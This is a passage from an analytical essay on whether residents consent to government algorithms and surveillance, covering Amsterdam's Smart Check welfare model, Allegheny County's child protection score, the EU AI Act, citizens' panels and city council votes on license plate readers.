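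Part of the police force's defence was that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a facial recognition match. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that a human check does not show whether the software is biased. An officer had also reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias. Almost everyone in both the true and the false matches was white. But the alerts alone cannot show whether the software misidentifies one group more often, because that depends on how many people from each group walked past without triggering an alert. The force deleted those people's faces almost at once to protect their privacy, so it needed a separate test for bias.

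The supplier would not release its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court thought the refusal might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate the duty. It also did not matter that the force was only running a trial. The judges said that getting the information might be even more important before or during a trial.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read the case as deciding who must test a government algorithm, the government or the person it affects. In England the burden starts with the government, and the same duty would apply to a council that buys a benefits-scoring system. A council that lacks the information it needs must get it, and the court said this will frequently mean consulting the groups concerned. This is the closest English law comes to requiring a council to ask people about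 an algorithm.

However, the duty governs only how an authority decides, so a council that investigates bias rigorously and adopts the system anyway has probably complied. Bridges also won only a declaration, partly because both sides agreed that he needed nothing more.

A second challenge, to London's Metropolitan Police, failed in April 2026. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community volunteer whom officers stopped and questioned after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court held that the force's policy limited officers' discretion enough to be lawful. The claimants had not relied on the equality duty, so the judgment does not affect that part of Bridges. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that Silkie Carlo directs, is raising money for an appeal. The judges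 stressed that they were not ruling on whether facial recognition is a good way to police London, so people who object to the technology itself have to persuade politicians.

### Europe's impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes systems that help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits as high-risk. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it might harm them. It also covers human oversight and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then reports the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. A chatbot that only answers enquiries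 is generally not classed as high-risk, but the Act requires its provider to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

The article doesn't require the body to consult the people affected. Consultation is mentioned only in the Act's introductory notes, which explain the law but create no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, public bodies "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". Europe's general data protection law goes a little further. When it requires an impact assessment for a risky use of personal data, whoever carries out the assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but again only "where appropriate", so officials can often decide not to.

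Article 27 does not require publication of the assessment either, but another part of the Act, as passed in 2024, requires public bodies to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database with a summary of the assessment. Residents could then learn what risks the city had identified, but probably too late to influence the decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed most of them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission had argued that the technical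 standards were not ready, and an assessment without clear standards may well be a formality. Still, a city that introduces a benefits model in early 2027 will not need a fundamental rights assessment first, and data protection law will be the main check on the model.

### Public lists of algorithms

Governments have often used scoring systems without telling anyone. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that several Dutch councils were using software to predict benefit fraud, and that one of them wanted to remain secret. The national government's own system, SyRI, had cross-referenced personal data to find possible fraud since 2014. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had raised major objections. Campaigners had to go to court to stop it, as Vervloesem (2020) recounts in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*.

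The Netherlands now has a national register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, where public bodies describe their algorithms. It includes an entry for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. According to the entry, the model learned from historical cases, uses 15 data points and passes applications to a member of staff. The entry also describes the city's bias analysis and says that the city will decide after a pilot whether the method is better for residents. It is a good plain-language notice, but Amsterdam submitted it in spring 2023, more than three years after it started work on the model.

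New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires each agency to report every year on the algorithmic tools it used in the previous calendar year to make or support decisions that materially affect the public. The report includes each tool's purpose, the data it uses, any vendor and the date the agency started using it. The city publishes the combined list. Residents can't learn about a new system from the list before an agency starts using it, and the law gives them no right to object to the listed tools.

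A list can still give residents somewhere to start. They can ask a council member to hold a hearing, compare one agency's claims with another's, or request the underlying records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that when reporters asked, Amsterdam released its code and documents without resistance, then ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Few residents could do this kind of investigation themselves.

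Claimants may also want to see their own records, which no register contains. In a doctoral thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, Kersing (2026) quotes a citizen called Ceylan, who wants people on welfare to see every file, note and notification that the municipality holds about them. A person who has lost a month's income to an investigation needs to know how the model affected their own case, but a register only describes the model.

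### Amsterdam asked, and went ahead

Amsterdam had good reasons to want a better way of choosing which welfare applicants to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that its Smart Check model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. The designers left gender and nationality out of the model and chose a type of algorithm whose reasoning people can follow.

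In autumn 2021 staff presented the plan to Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the members advised the city to stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. They also thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud, and objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

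The city dropped age from the model, reduced the number of other variables and carried on. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) warn of "pseudo-participation" in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* and suggest recording what public input changed. By that measure, the Participation Council had real influence over the design but none over whether the project continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole group would have backed Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may have been right, but if officials expect a no and plan to proceed anyway, they are asking for advice on details and should say so.

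The city could have stopped the project at any time, because it had built the model in-house and had no multi-year vendor contract to pay for. Officials consulted people who had no power to refuse the model, but not the elected city council, which could have insisted on stopping. The council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month in which officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that members were "being informed" when they should have had a discussion.

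The councillors also missed the political choice of how to define bias in the model. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show why the definition mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

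The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and Dutch applicants worse on the third, where a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. If one group's applications need investigation more often, no imperfect model can equalise every such measure. The city chose the second to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That reason is sensible, but reasonable people could prefer another measure, and nobody elected had debated the choice.

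Staff then corrected the model by changing how much weight it gave to past cases involving Western and non-Western nationals. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the old data, although the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In the 2023 pilot, which processed nearly 1,600 real applications, Dutch applicants were instead more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

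Lighthouse Reports and the city give conflicting accounts of the model's accuracy. Lighthouse found that the pilot mostly increased investigations and barely improved the chance of finding an application that needed one. The city reported on its platform that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, and that the bias results were inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published the counts behind it, though the city supplied those counts and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

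Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Staff had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. The city council held a technical session on the evaluation and in April 2024 agreed with the decision to stop. By then Amsterdam had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Unlike with most pilots, the city had set conditions and ended the project when it could not meet them.

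After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose choices its earlier tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the difficult part of the decision. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always complained about it. Its members had wanted the city to work on low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants, but the city had asked them only about a model for detecting errors. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

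### Allegheny County's reviews

Allegheny County has used a child protection score since 2016. It held community meetings about the tool and sought more outside scrutiny than most governments do. Before the launch, it commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social welfare scholar at Berkeley. They judged the tool ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations, and argued that declining to use the most accurate measure of risk would raise ethical problems of its own. The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University researchers, who reported in 2019 that the tool had modestly improved the identification of children who needed help.

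In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the score confuses poverty with bad parenting. The county's records show when a family uses public treatment but not when it pays for private therapy. In 2023 the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit, examined the model's design and argued that apparently technical choices, such as how to group the scores and which records to count, were policy decisions that affected racial disparities. The Associated Press reported the same year that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into complaints that the tool might discriminate against parents with disabilities.

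The 2026 study of the tool found a narrower racial gap in investigations after adoption, which is a serious answer to some of this criticism. It doesn't settle Eubanks's objection, because the tool could treat Black and White families more alike and still subject poor families of both races to more scrutiny. Neither a study nor an ethical review can show that the people affected had any power over the decision.

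At the meetings, residents could question the data and the rules, but the department did not need their agreement, and families could not opt out of being scored. A good argument against letting them opt out is that parents who are harming a child would be among the first to do so, and the child can't consent either way. That argument is weaker where the county only offers help. Hello Baby, the county's later programme for parents of newborns, also uses a predictive model but lets families opt out.

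The objection to individual refusal doesn't apply to collective refusal. Oregon's child welfare agency, which had modelled its screening tool on Allegheny's, announced in 2022 that it would stop using it, soon after the Associated Press published an investigation of Allegheny's tool. So a government can still give up a tool that has become part of daily work. In Allegheny County, that choice lies with the county's leaders, and parents who object have no scheduled opportunity to ask them to stop using the tool.

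## Do public hearings and citizens' panels speak for residents?

Parents in Allegheny County have no set occasion to ask the county to drop its screening tool. In Eureka, a city of about 26,000 people on California's north coast, residents could object to license plate readers before the police bought any. When the city council considered the police proposal in February 2025, all but one of about 50 speakers opposed it, and the council rejected it unanimously. KMUD's *License Plate Readers Rejected in Eureka* reports that council members supported the police chief, Brian Stephens, but that national events weighed on their decision.

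Eureka's residents may not have wanted the cameras, but the speakers' opposition doesn't establish that, because the speakers were only about one in 500 residents and chose themselves. If 30% of residents had supported the cameras and the city had drawn its 50 speakers at random, the chance of getting one supporter or none would have been about one in 2.5 million. So either support in Eureka was far lower than pollsters find nationally, or most supporters didn't attend.

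The speakers in February were addressing a council that already had doubts. In October 2024 Stephens had asked for 21 Flock cameras on the main roads, at about $74,000 for the first year, and called them a "force multiplier" for a department that could no longer rely on patrols alone. According to the local news site Lost Coast Outpost, every council member raised concerns about privacy and data sharing. Kati Moulton asked what would stop police in another state from bypassing Eureka's police by serving a warrant on Amazon, which stores Flock's data. Flock's representative had no clear answer. The council voted 5–0 to postpone the decision until the city attorney and the city's police oversight board had reviewed the draft policy.

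A similar crowd got a different result in the surrounding county. The Humboldt County sheriff already had seven fixed plate readers and two mobile ones, which cost $21,000 a year. When the Board of Supervisors discussed them on 2 June 2026, only two of dozens of speakers were in favour, according to *Flocked Up?* (2026), a local news report. Sheriff Billy Honsal said the cameras had helped to solve a homicide and find missing people in a rural county with few deputies. The supervisors left the cameras in place and voted to form a committee to propose rules. A motion to cut the $21,000 from the sheriff's budget failed because nobody seconded it. Refusing a new system is easier than removing one that an elected sheriff already uses, and this probably mattered more than the number of speakers.

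Eureka's city council doesn't always side with the people at its meetings either. In May 2025 it voted down an ordinance on homelessness after hundreds of people came to two meetings, mostly to oppose it, and gave seven hours of testimony in total, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Eureka City Council votes down proposed ordinance that some say criminalized homelessness* (2025). But in January 2026 it unanimously let the police research drones despite public concern about surveillance, Lost Coast Outpost reports.

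Officials often treat the people who turn up at hearings as speaking for the whole city. When Mountain View, California, ended its Flock contract in February 2026, its mayor said that after "significant feedback from residents" the council had found that the programme did not reflect the community's priorities (City of Mountain View, 2026). In Santa Cruz, after about 50 commenters urged the council to drop Flock, members voted 6–1 to do so but left room for another vendor (Santa Cruz Local, 2026). Both councils also had reasons that did not depend on how many people came, including evidence that outside agencies had searched local data.

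### Who comes to meetings

The best evidence on who speaks at local meetings comes from housing. For a 2019 paper, *Who Participates in Local Government?*, the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings held from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston. The minutes typically name the people who spoke about a proposed development. The researchers coded whether each of more than 3,000 speakers supported or opposed the development, then matched the names to the voter file and property records to compare the speakers with all registered voters in the same places.

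About 63% of the speakers opposed the new housing, 15% supported it, and the rest were neutral. Speakers were older than other voters, more often male, and more likely to be longtime residents and to vote in local elections. Roughly three quarters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of registered voters.

To find out whether the speakers shared their neighbours' views, the researchers looked at a 2010 referendum on repealing a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. About 58% of Massachusetts voters chose to keep the law. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a person can support affordable housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door. However, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 58% and 15%.

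Making meetings easier to attend doesn't seem to help much. When the pandemic moved these meetings online, people could comment from home. Einstein, Glick, Palmer and Luisa Godinez Puig studied the online meetings in *Still Muted* (2023) and found that the speakers were about as unrepresentative as before, and about as opposed to new housing. Inconvenience was apparently not the main thing that kept other people away.

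### From housing to cameras

Part of the finding should also apply to surveillance, for the same reason. A homeowner next to a building site knows how the project will affect noise and parking, while the people who would live there in three years don't yet know that they will, and may not even live in the town. Similarly, a driver can't know that a plate reader will help recover their stolen car next spring. People who expect to benefit only a little have weak reasons to spend an evening at a council meeting, so hearings on cameras probably under-represent them.

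In the National Policing Institute's 2026 survey, 67.6% of 25- to 34-year-olds opposed plate readers, compared with 40.6% of people over 64, and no age group under 65 had more supporters than opponents. If older homeowners dominated hearings on cameras, as they do housing meetings, the testimony should lean towards the police. The near-unanimous opposition in Eureka and Humboldt County must therefore have another cause, most likely that opponents felt strongly and were well organised. A council can't learn from a housing study how many of the speakers a campaign group brought.

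Hearings on surveillance also give some people a reason to stay away that hearings on housing do not. An immigrant without secure status who objects to plate readers has to do so in front of the police chief, usually on video and often after giving a name. Someone who fears that local police data will reach immigration agents may see speaking as the most dangerous option. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, that person's silence does not count as consent, because objecting could seriously harm them. Supporters may also have reason to stay silent. Someone whose abusive former partner was caught with the help of a camera may have a powerful story but not want to tell it at a televised meeting.

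A hearing can exaggerate the share of residents who object and still leave out some of the most serious objections. Polls can also miss serious objections. Navigator Research found that 29% of Hispanic respondents put the sharing of driver data with agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among their top three concerns about Flock cameras. But the poll covered only registered voters, who are citizens, so it excluded noncitizens, including many of the people with the most to fear from that sharing.

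Even the number of people who speak at a hearing can be uncertain. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) put the number of speakers at December's council meeting at more than 100, while KPBS reported hundreds, and accounts of the hearing in Troy differed just as widely.

### What polls add

There is no comparable poll of Eureka, but national opinion has moved since its hearing. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, which reposts a TechCrunch article, describes a YouGov survey of 20,000 people in which 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. A year earlier, most respondents had been in favour. The Eureka speakers' views therefore probably differed from national opinion much more in February 2025 than in the summer of 2026. Even if Eureka's residents had divided as the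 country did in 2026, opponents would have had to be about 40 times as likely to speak as supporters to produce the hearing's 49-to-1 split.

Other recent surveys had results similar to YouGov's. A national Marquette Law School Poll (2026) in early September found majorities opposed to Flock cameras. In a Marquette poll of registered voters in Wisconsin, 63% called the cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy and 37% called them an important tool for police investigations (Styf 2026, *Poll*).

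| Survey | Who answered | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, reported by Slashdot | 20,000 people across the US | 46% | 38% |
| National Policing Institute | 1,435 US adults from an opt-in online panel | 54.4% | 34.6% |
| Navigator Research | 1,000 registered voters, plus extra interviews with minority voters | about 53% | about 30% |
| Marquette in Wisconsin, reported by Styf | Registered voters in one state | 63% | 37% |

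The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. Before Wisconsin voters answered, the pollster told them that Flock had 120,000 cameras that let the company and law enforcement track vehicles. Voters then had to choose between two statements that a reasonable person could believe together, since a useful police tool may also violate privacy. Navigator is a progressive group. The National Policing Institute's respondents had volunteered for online surveys, so its results carry no conventional margin of error. Because four surveys with such different flaws agree, they are good evidence that opponents now outnumber supporters nationally, but weak evidence about any one city. Flock's own survey in Cleveland found 55% support, and although the company had an interest in that result, opinion in a city can differ from opinion nationally.

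Surveys can also show what residents would accept, which two-minute speeches at a hearing rarely do. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 44.8% wanted agencies to keep existing plate readers under new restrictions, 15.6% wanted to keep them as they were, and a third wanted to end the programmes, according to Police1. Counting the speakers in Humboldt County would not have revealed that much support for the middle position. The most commonly chosen safeguard was an independent external audit, at 41.8%.

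The same survey found that 57.5% of respondents expected their support to rise if their department adopted the safeguards they had picked. One-sided messages shifted policy preferences by only 3.0 points in one direction and 4.4 in the other. The institute concludes that governance changes opinion and messaging does not. That may be right, but it compares a measured change with people's predictions about themselves, which tend to be too high. A police department that commissions an audit therefore can't assume that more than half of residents will become more supportive of the cameras.

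In the survey, 31.6% of people who placed their local department in the top third for fairness and respect still opposed plate readers, so opposition does not necessarily mean hostility to the police.

Cities can survey their own residents. In Detroit's survey, support for using AI to identify suspects almost exactly matched opposition, which would have surprised a council that had heard only from activists or only from the police. But people answer polls in seconds, often without having thought about the subject. Navigator found that 17% of respondents were unsure about police use of Flock cameras, and the survey gave them no chance to ask who holds the data, as Moulton did.

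### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel tries to get considered answers from a fair cross-section of residents chosen by lot. The commissioning body first sets a question, such as under what conditions, if any, the police should use plate readers. The organisers then post invitations to several thousand random addresses, and often only a few in a hundred people volunteer. A second draw selects perhaps 40 volunteers whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and neighbourhood matches the census. Some organisers also match the panel to residents' prior attitudes to the subject, which would be wise for plate readers, because residents who distrust the city may throw its letters away.

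Panel members are usually paid and sometimes get help with childcare. Over several days they hear from and question witnesses on different sides. An advisory group often checks that the evidence is balanced. Members then work in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and vote on them. Many panels publish only the recommendations that win a large majority, along with a note of what the minority thought. The commissioning body receives the report and replies if it has promised to.

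Citizens' panels can show where people draw distinctions between uses of AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a 2021 paper by van der Veer and colleagues, describes two juries of 18 people that each met for five days, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, England. Jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that could better explain their decisions, in four imagined uses. They preferred accuracy for the two healthcare uses but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. A council could learn more from these preferences than from asking whether residents support AI, because they bear directly on what to demand from a vendor.

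The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, ran a larger exercise on facial recognition and other technologies that identify people by their bodies. Its Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the public, who began meeting in Bristol and Manchester in early 2020 and finished online because of the pandemic. They heard from police, regulators, developers and campaigners, and considered what is acceptable in the use of these technologies. The institute published their 30 recommendations in 2021. Members mostly asked for conditions rather than a general ban. They wanted stronger legislation, an independent body with real authority over the technology, and minimum standards for systems to meet before use. These requests resemble the most popular answer in the American plate reader survey, even though the council's members lived in another country and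 had far more time to think.

No public authority had promised to follow the Biometrics Council's advice. A local panel can have a more direct influence on policy. In 2021 Camden council in London asked a panel of residents to help write principles for its use of people's data, and it adopted the resulting Data Charter in January 2022. The panel shaped the general rules but did not vote on any particular system. That may be the best use of a panel, since principles last longer than contracts, but someone still has to check each purchase against them.

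Panels have a representation problem too. The second draw corrects only for traits the organisers measure, and people who will give up several weekends to discuss public policy surely differ from their neighbours in other ways. Small groups also get few seats. In a panel of 40, a community that makes up 5% of the city would have two members, and without the matching step there would be a 13% chance that it had none. Two members can give the others new information, but they will rarely win a vote.

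Cost is a harder problem to solve. Fulay and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Eureka's cameras would have cost $74,000 in their first year. A city can hardly justify spending more on the decision than on the system, unless the decision will last for years or cover many purchases. Smaller juries are cheaper, and neighbouring cities could share one, as they already share contracts.

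### Do people accept the result?

Councils may also hope that a panel or a direct vote will lead the losing side to accept a decision. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg tested this in *Which decision-making arrangements generate the strongest legitimacy beliefs?* (2012), a field experiment in Swedish schools. They randomly varied how a real decision was made in each class. Pupils thought the decision most legitimate when they had been personally involved, above all by voting on it themselves.

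Seven years later, some of the same researchers reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), which reports a large set of experiments, some with imagined cases and some in real settings. Fair procedures made people slightly more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. A resident who thinks plate readers are an abuse of power will probably not accept them just because the process was good. Schoolchildren deciding something minor may be easier to win over than adults arguing about the police.

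Panels seem to have some effect on people who took no part in them. Daan Jacobs and Wesley Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?* (2021), found in a survey experiment that people saw a public decision as more legitimate when a citizens' panel had been involved than when citizens had no role. However, people usually read about a panel whose advice had some influence, and a city may not follow its panel's advice.

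In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere report an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision that politicians made in the ordinary way. Others read about one on which the government had first consulted a citizens' panel and had either adopted its recommendations or not. Political support was higher than under the ordinary process when the government adopted the recommendations in full, and lower when it did not. Amsterdam's officials took a similar risk when they consulted the Participation Council about Smart Check and continued the project after its members advised them to stop.

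A council should therefore decide what it will do with a panel's recommendations before it convenes the panel. It could promise to adopt any recommendation that most panel members support, or to explain in writing why it won't. The Belgian evidence calls for some caution, because participants reacted to a short text and not to months of argument in their own city. Making a panel's advice fully binding would also create a problem, because voters can't remove 40 people chosen by lot. Under the test of authorisation, the elected members still have to make the decision and answer for it.

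A council could also use these findings cynically, to gain credit without risk, by convening panels only on questions where it expects agreement, such as how long to keep data, and never on whether to buy the cameras. Such panels would count as a success in experiments on perceived legitimacy but would fail the test of real choice.

### Should the people affected share the power?

Even a well-designed panel has influence only for as long as officials grant it. K. Sabeel Rahman and Jocelyn Simonson, two American law professors, argue in *The Institutional Design of Community Control* that people whom government has long ignored need a hearing and also the power to make decisions that stick even when others resist. They draw on grassroots campaigns, such as the Movement for Black Lives' demand for direct community control of law enforcement. They also doubt that consensus is the right aim.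 In their view, some groups already have more influence, so a democratic reform should help the others oppose official decisions from inside the institutions that make them.

Rahman and Simonson propose judging a local body by whether it has authority or merely gives input, whether its composition guarantees seats for people without much power and keeps those members independent, and whether it acts early enough to affect how resources are shared out. Existing arrangements look weaker by these criteria than by a count of meetings. Oakland's privacy commission acts early but only advises. Amsterdam's Participation Council had the right people on it, but it came in late and lacked authority. Both bodies rank below the rungs of Arnstein's ladder where citizens begin to have power.

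The evidence from Boston poses a problem for this argument. If power passes to whoever takes part in a neighbourhood meeting, it may pass to older homeowners with free time, who in housing would have used it to keep newcomers out. Rahman and Simonson recognise this danger. They call the word "community" fraught, open to vagueness and co-optation, and they don't claim that local control is always the best approach. They respond with the rule on composition, which would reserve places for groups that usually lose.

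Reserved places work best when the city can identify the people a system affects. A body that oversees a welfare fraud model can draw its members from welfare recipients, and choosing them by lottery would help to answer the objection that volunteers are not typical. The affected community is much harder to define for plate readers, because every driver is in the database, including commuters from the next town. Residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may be the most likely both to suffer a wrongful stop and to have a car stolen. They won't all agree, and the polls don't suggest that opinion divides neatly by race. The National Policing Institute found that respondents differed more by age than by race or ethnicity. In Navigator's poll, Black respondents' most common concern, picked by 38%, was that hackers or other unauthorised people would get into the system. An independent audit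 might ease that worry, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to having the cameras at all.

A council can share power without handing over the whole decision. It could let an affected group's representatives delay a purchase until officials answer their objections in writing, give them joint control of the use policy and the audits, or require more than a bare majority to overrule them. Each option gives objectors bargaining power while elected members remain responsible for the result. The drawback is that a small, possibly unrepresentative body can delay a system that most residents want. Such powers would be excessive for a chatbot, but they are easier to justify for a system that people can't avoid and that mostly affects groups that seldom win elections.

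The case for randomly selected panels is strongest for residents who can't vote. A non-citizen who drives through Eureka every day would have been in the police camera database like everyone else, but can't vote for the council and normally couldn't vote in a local referendum. An invitation sent to a random address can reach that person, although they may be very reluctant to answer a letter from the city about police cameras. An organisation they already trust, such as a church or a legal aid group, may be better placed to bring their objections to the council without naming them.

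## When may a council go ahead although residents object?

A council can hear everyone who wants to speak and still have to decide against some of them. On 18 August 2026 nearly 30 people addressed the Oklahoma City Council about its contract for 90 Flock plate readers. None supported renewing it, and opponents brought more than 2,200 signatures. At the same meeting the police chief, Ron Bacy, disclosed two cases in which officers had misused the system. The council then renewed the contract 5–3, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (2026). The council had the legal power to do this, but whether its decision was legitimate depends on how good its reasons were and on whether some objections should have stopped it whatever the majority thought.

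### Why elected members may overrule a hearing

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. On this view, a council that simply obeys the residents at a meeting isn't doing its job. Council members have to weigh cameras against patrols and street lighting, and they can question the police chief for an hour, while a resident may have two minutes to speak.

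But the argument applies only to members who exercise judgement and explain it. Of the five who voted yes in Oklahoma City, only Councilman Todd Stone gave reasons at the meeting, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback*. Stone said camera technology had helped to recover his own stolen car. Mayor David Holt had argued in April, four months before the chief's disclosure, that people have no expectation of privacy in public. The chief replied to residents who came to talk about misuse, but most of the members who outvoted them did not, so the council passes the test of fair hearing only weakly.

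Members can also say that speakers may be a minority, as the evidence from housing meetings suggests. But a member who relies on a silent majority should have some local evidence of it. Holt may have been right that most residents shared his view, but national polls already had opponents ahead by that summer. In Cleveland, Councilwoman Jasmin Santana surveyed her ward and found 48% against the cameras and 43% for them, according to the local news site Signal Cleveland. She voted no, but a member who voted yes could fairly have cited the survey in reply to a hostile crowd.

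Public support at meetings can also mislead a council. Bishop Tony Minor told Signal Cleveland that a consultant had asked him to speak in favor of the cameras, and that the consulting firm was annoyed when he sounded half-hearted. At a meeting in Richmond, California, residents accused a regular pro-Flock speaker of taking the company's money. He had told a radio station that "they do pay me for my time", but Flock's representative denied paying him.

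The argument about people who stay at home is better than the argument about numbers. Next year's victims can't come to a hearing, so someone has to represent them. Bacy credited the cameras with helping to recover 1,280 vehicles, find 210 missing people and investigate 60 murders. How much future victims strengthen the case for going ahead depends on how many of those results the cameras caused.

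### How much do plate readers help?

Oklahoma City's figures, like Denver's and San Diego's, probably include cases that the police would have solved anyway. One resident, Jarrett Freeman, asked how detectives had solved such crimes before the cameras arrived in 2023. The question is a little unfair, because many crimes went unsolved, but the figures do lack a comparison with the period before the cameras.

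The cameras may be worth their price even if they were responsible for only some of the results credited to them. At the 2026 price of $270,000 a year, three years would cost $810,000, or about $630 for each of the 1,280 vehicles recovered. If only one in ten of those recoveries depended on the cameras, the cost would be about $6,300 a vehicle, not counting any help in the missing-person and murder cases. This estimate is rough because earlier contracts may have cost a different amount, and it leaves out any harm from recording everyone else.

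Cleveland officials told the council in a memo that the share of burglaries, assaults and robberies that police closed had risen from 15.5% before Flock to 18.7% after it. An extra 32 closed cases per thousand would be a useful gain if the cameras caused it. But staffing, the mix of crimes or better detective work could also have caused the rise, and the memo did not compare Cleveland with a similar city without cameras. According to a second memo, reported by Signal Cleveland, the department could not give a precise number of "crimes solved by Flock" without a significant review.

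Richmond's police turned their readers off in November 2025, but car theft in a city of that size varies too much for one winter to show whether the shutdown had an effect. The chief, Timothy Simmons, told the council in March 2026 that car thefts had since risen by 33%. Richmondside (2026) found that he had compared January and February 2026 (172 thefts) with the same months of 2025 (129). From December to February there were 256 thefts, 20% more than in the winter before. But there had been 335 two winters earlier, with the readers running, and the average for the previous four winters was 276. Councilmember Sue Wilson pointed out that November thefts had gone from 68 in 2024 to 103 in 2025, so the rise may have begun before the shutdown.

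Controlled studies handle this problem better, but they are few and mostly old. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned crime hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions to patrols with plate readers or ordinary policing, and reported in 2011 that the readers had no detectable effect on crime. In 2012 Bruce Taylor, Christopher Koper and Daniel Woods published a randomised experiment in Mesa, Arizona. Officers with readers scanned far more plates and found more stolen cars than officers who checked plates by hand, but the readers did not reduce car theft. In 2019 Koper and Lum found some signs that larger deployments help police solve car thefts and robberies.

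The two experiments tested a handful of readers on patrol cars, mainly to see whether they deterred crime. They don't prove that fixed networks, which detectives search afterwards, fail. Plate readers seem to help in particular cases, probably more with solving crimes than with preventing them, but nobody can say by how much. A council may act on uncertain evidence, as councils do on most things, but it should say that the benefit is uncertain and arrange to learn more. For example, it could install readers at a randomly chosen half of the suitable sites and compare the results with those at the other half.

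### Can voters put it right later?

By 1780 Burke had lost much of his support in Bristol, and he withdrew from the election there. Defenders of an unpopular council vote often rely on the same electoral check, since residents who dislike a contract can elect members who will end it.

Councils sometimes reverse these decisions after their membership changes or when an election is near. In Bandera, a small city in Texas, a previous council had approved a contract with Flock Safety. After months of opposition, a council with different members voted 3–2 to cancel it on 12 May 2026 (Bandera Bulletin, *Council votes to terminate Flock Safety contract*, 2026). Asheville, North Carolina, ended its Flock camera contract during a campaign in which several council members were seeking re-election. The vice mayor, Antanette Mosley, shared residents' concerns about Flock but was uncomfortable with making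 public safety policy "driven by the politics of the moment" (Walton, *Asheville City Council votes to end Flock camera contract 'immediately'*, 2026). Her worry is understandable. Still, elections are the check that is supposed to justify a council's freedom to ignore a hearing, and a council that changes course because an election is near is responding to that check.

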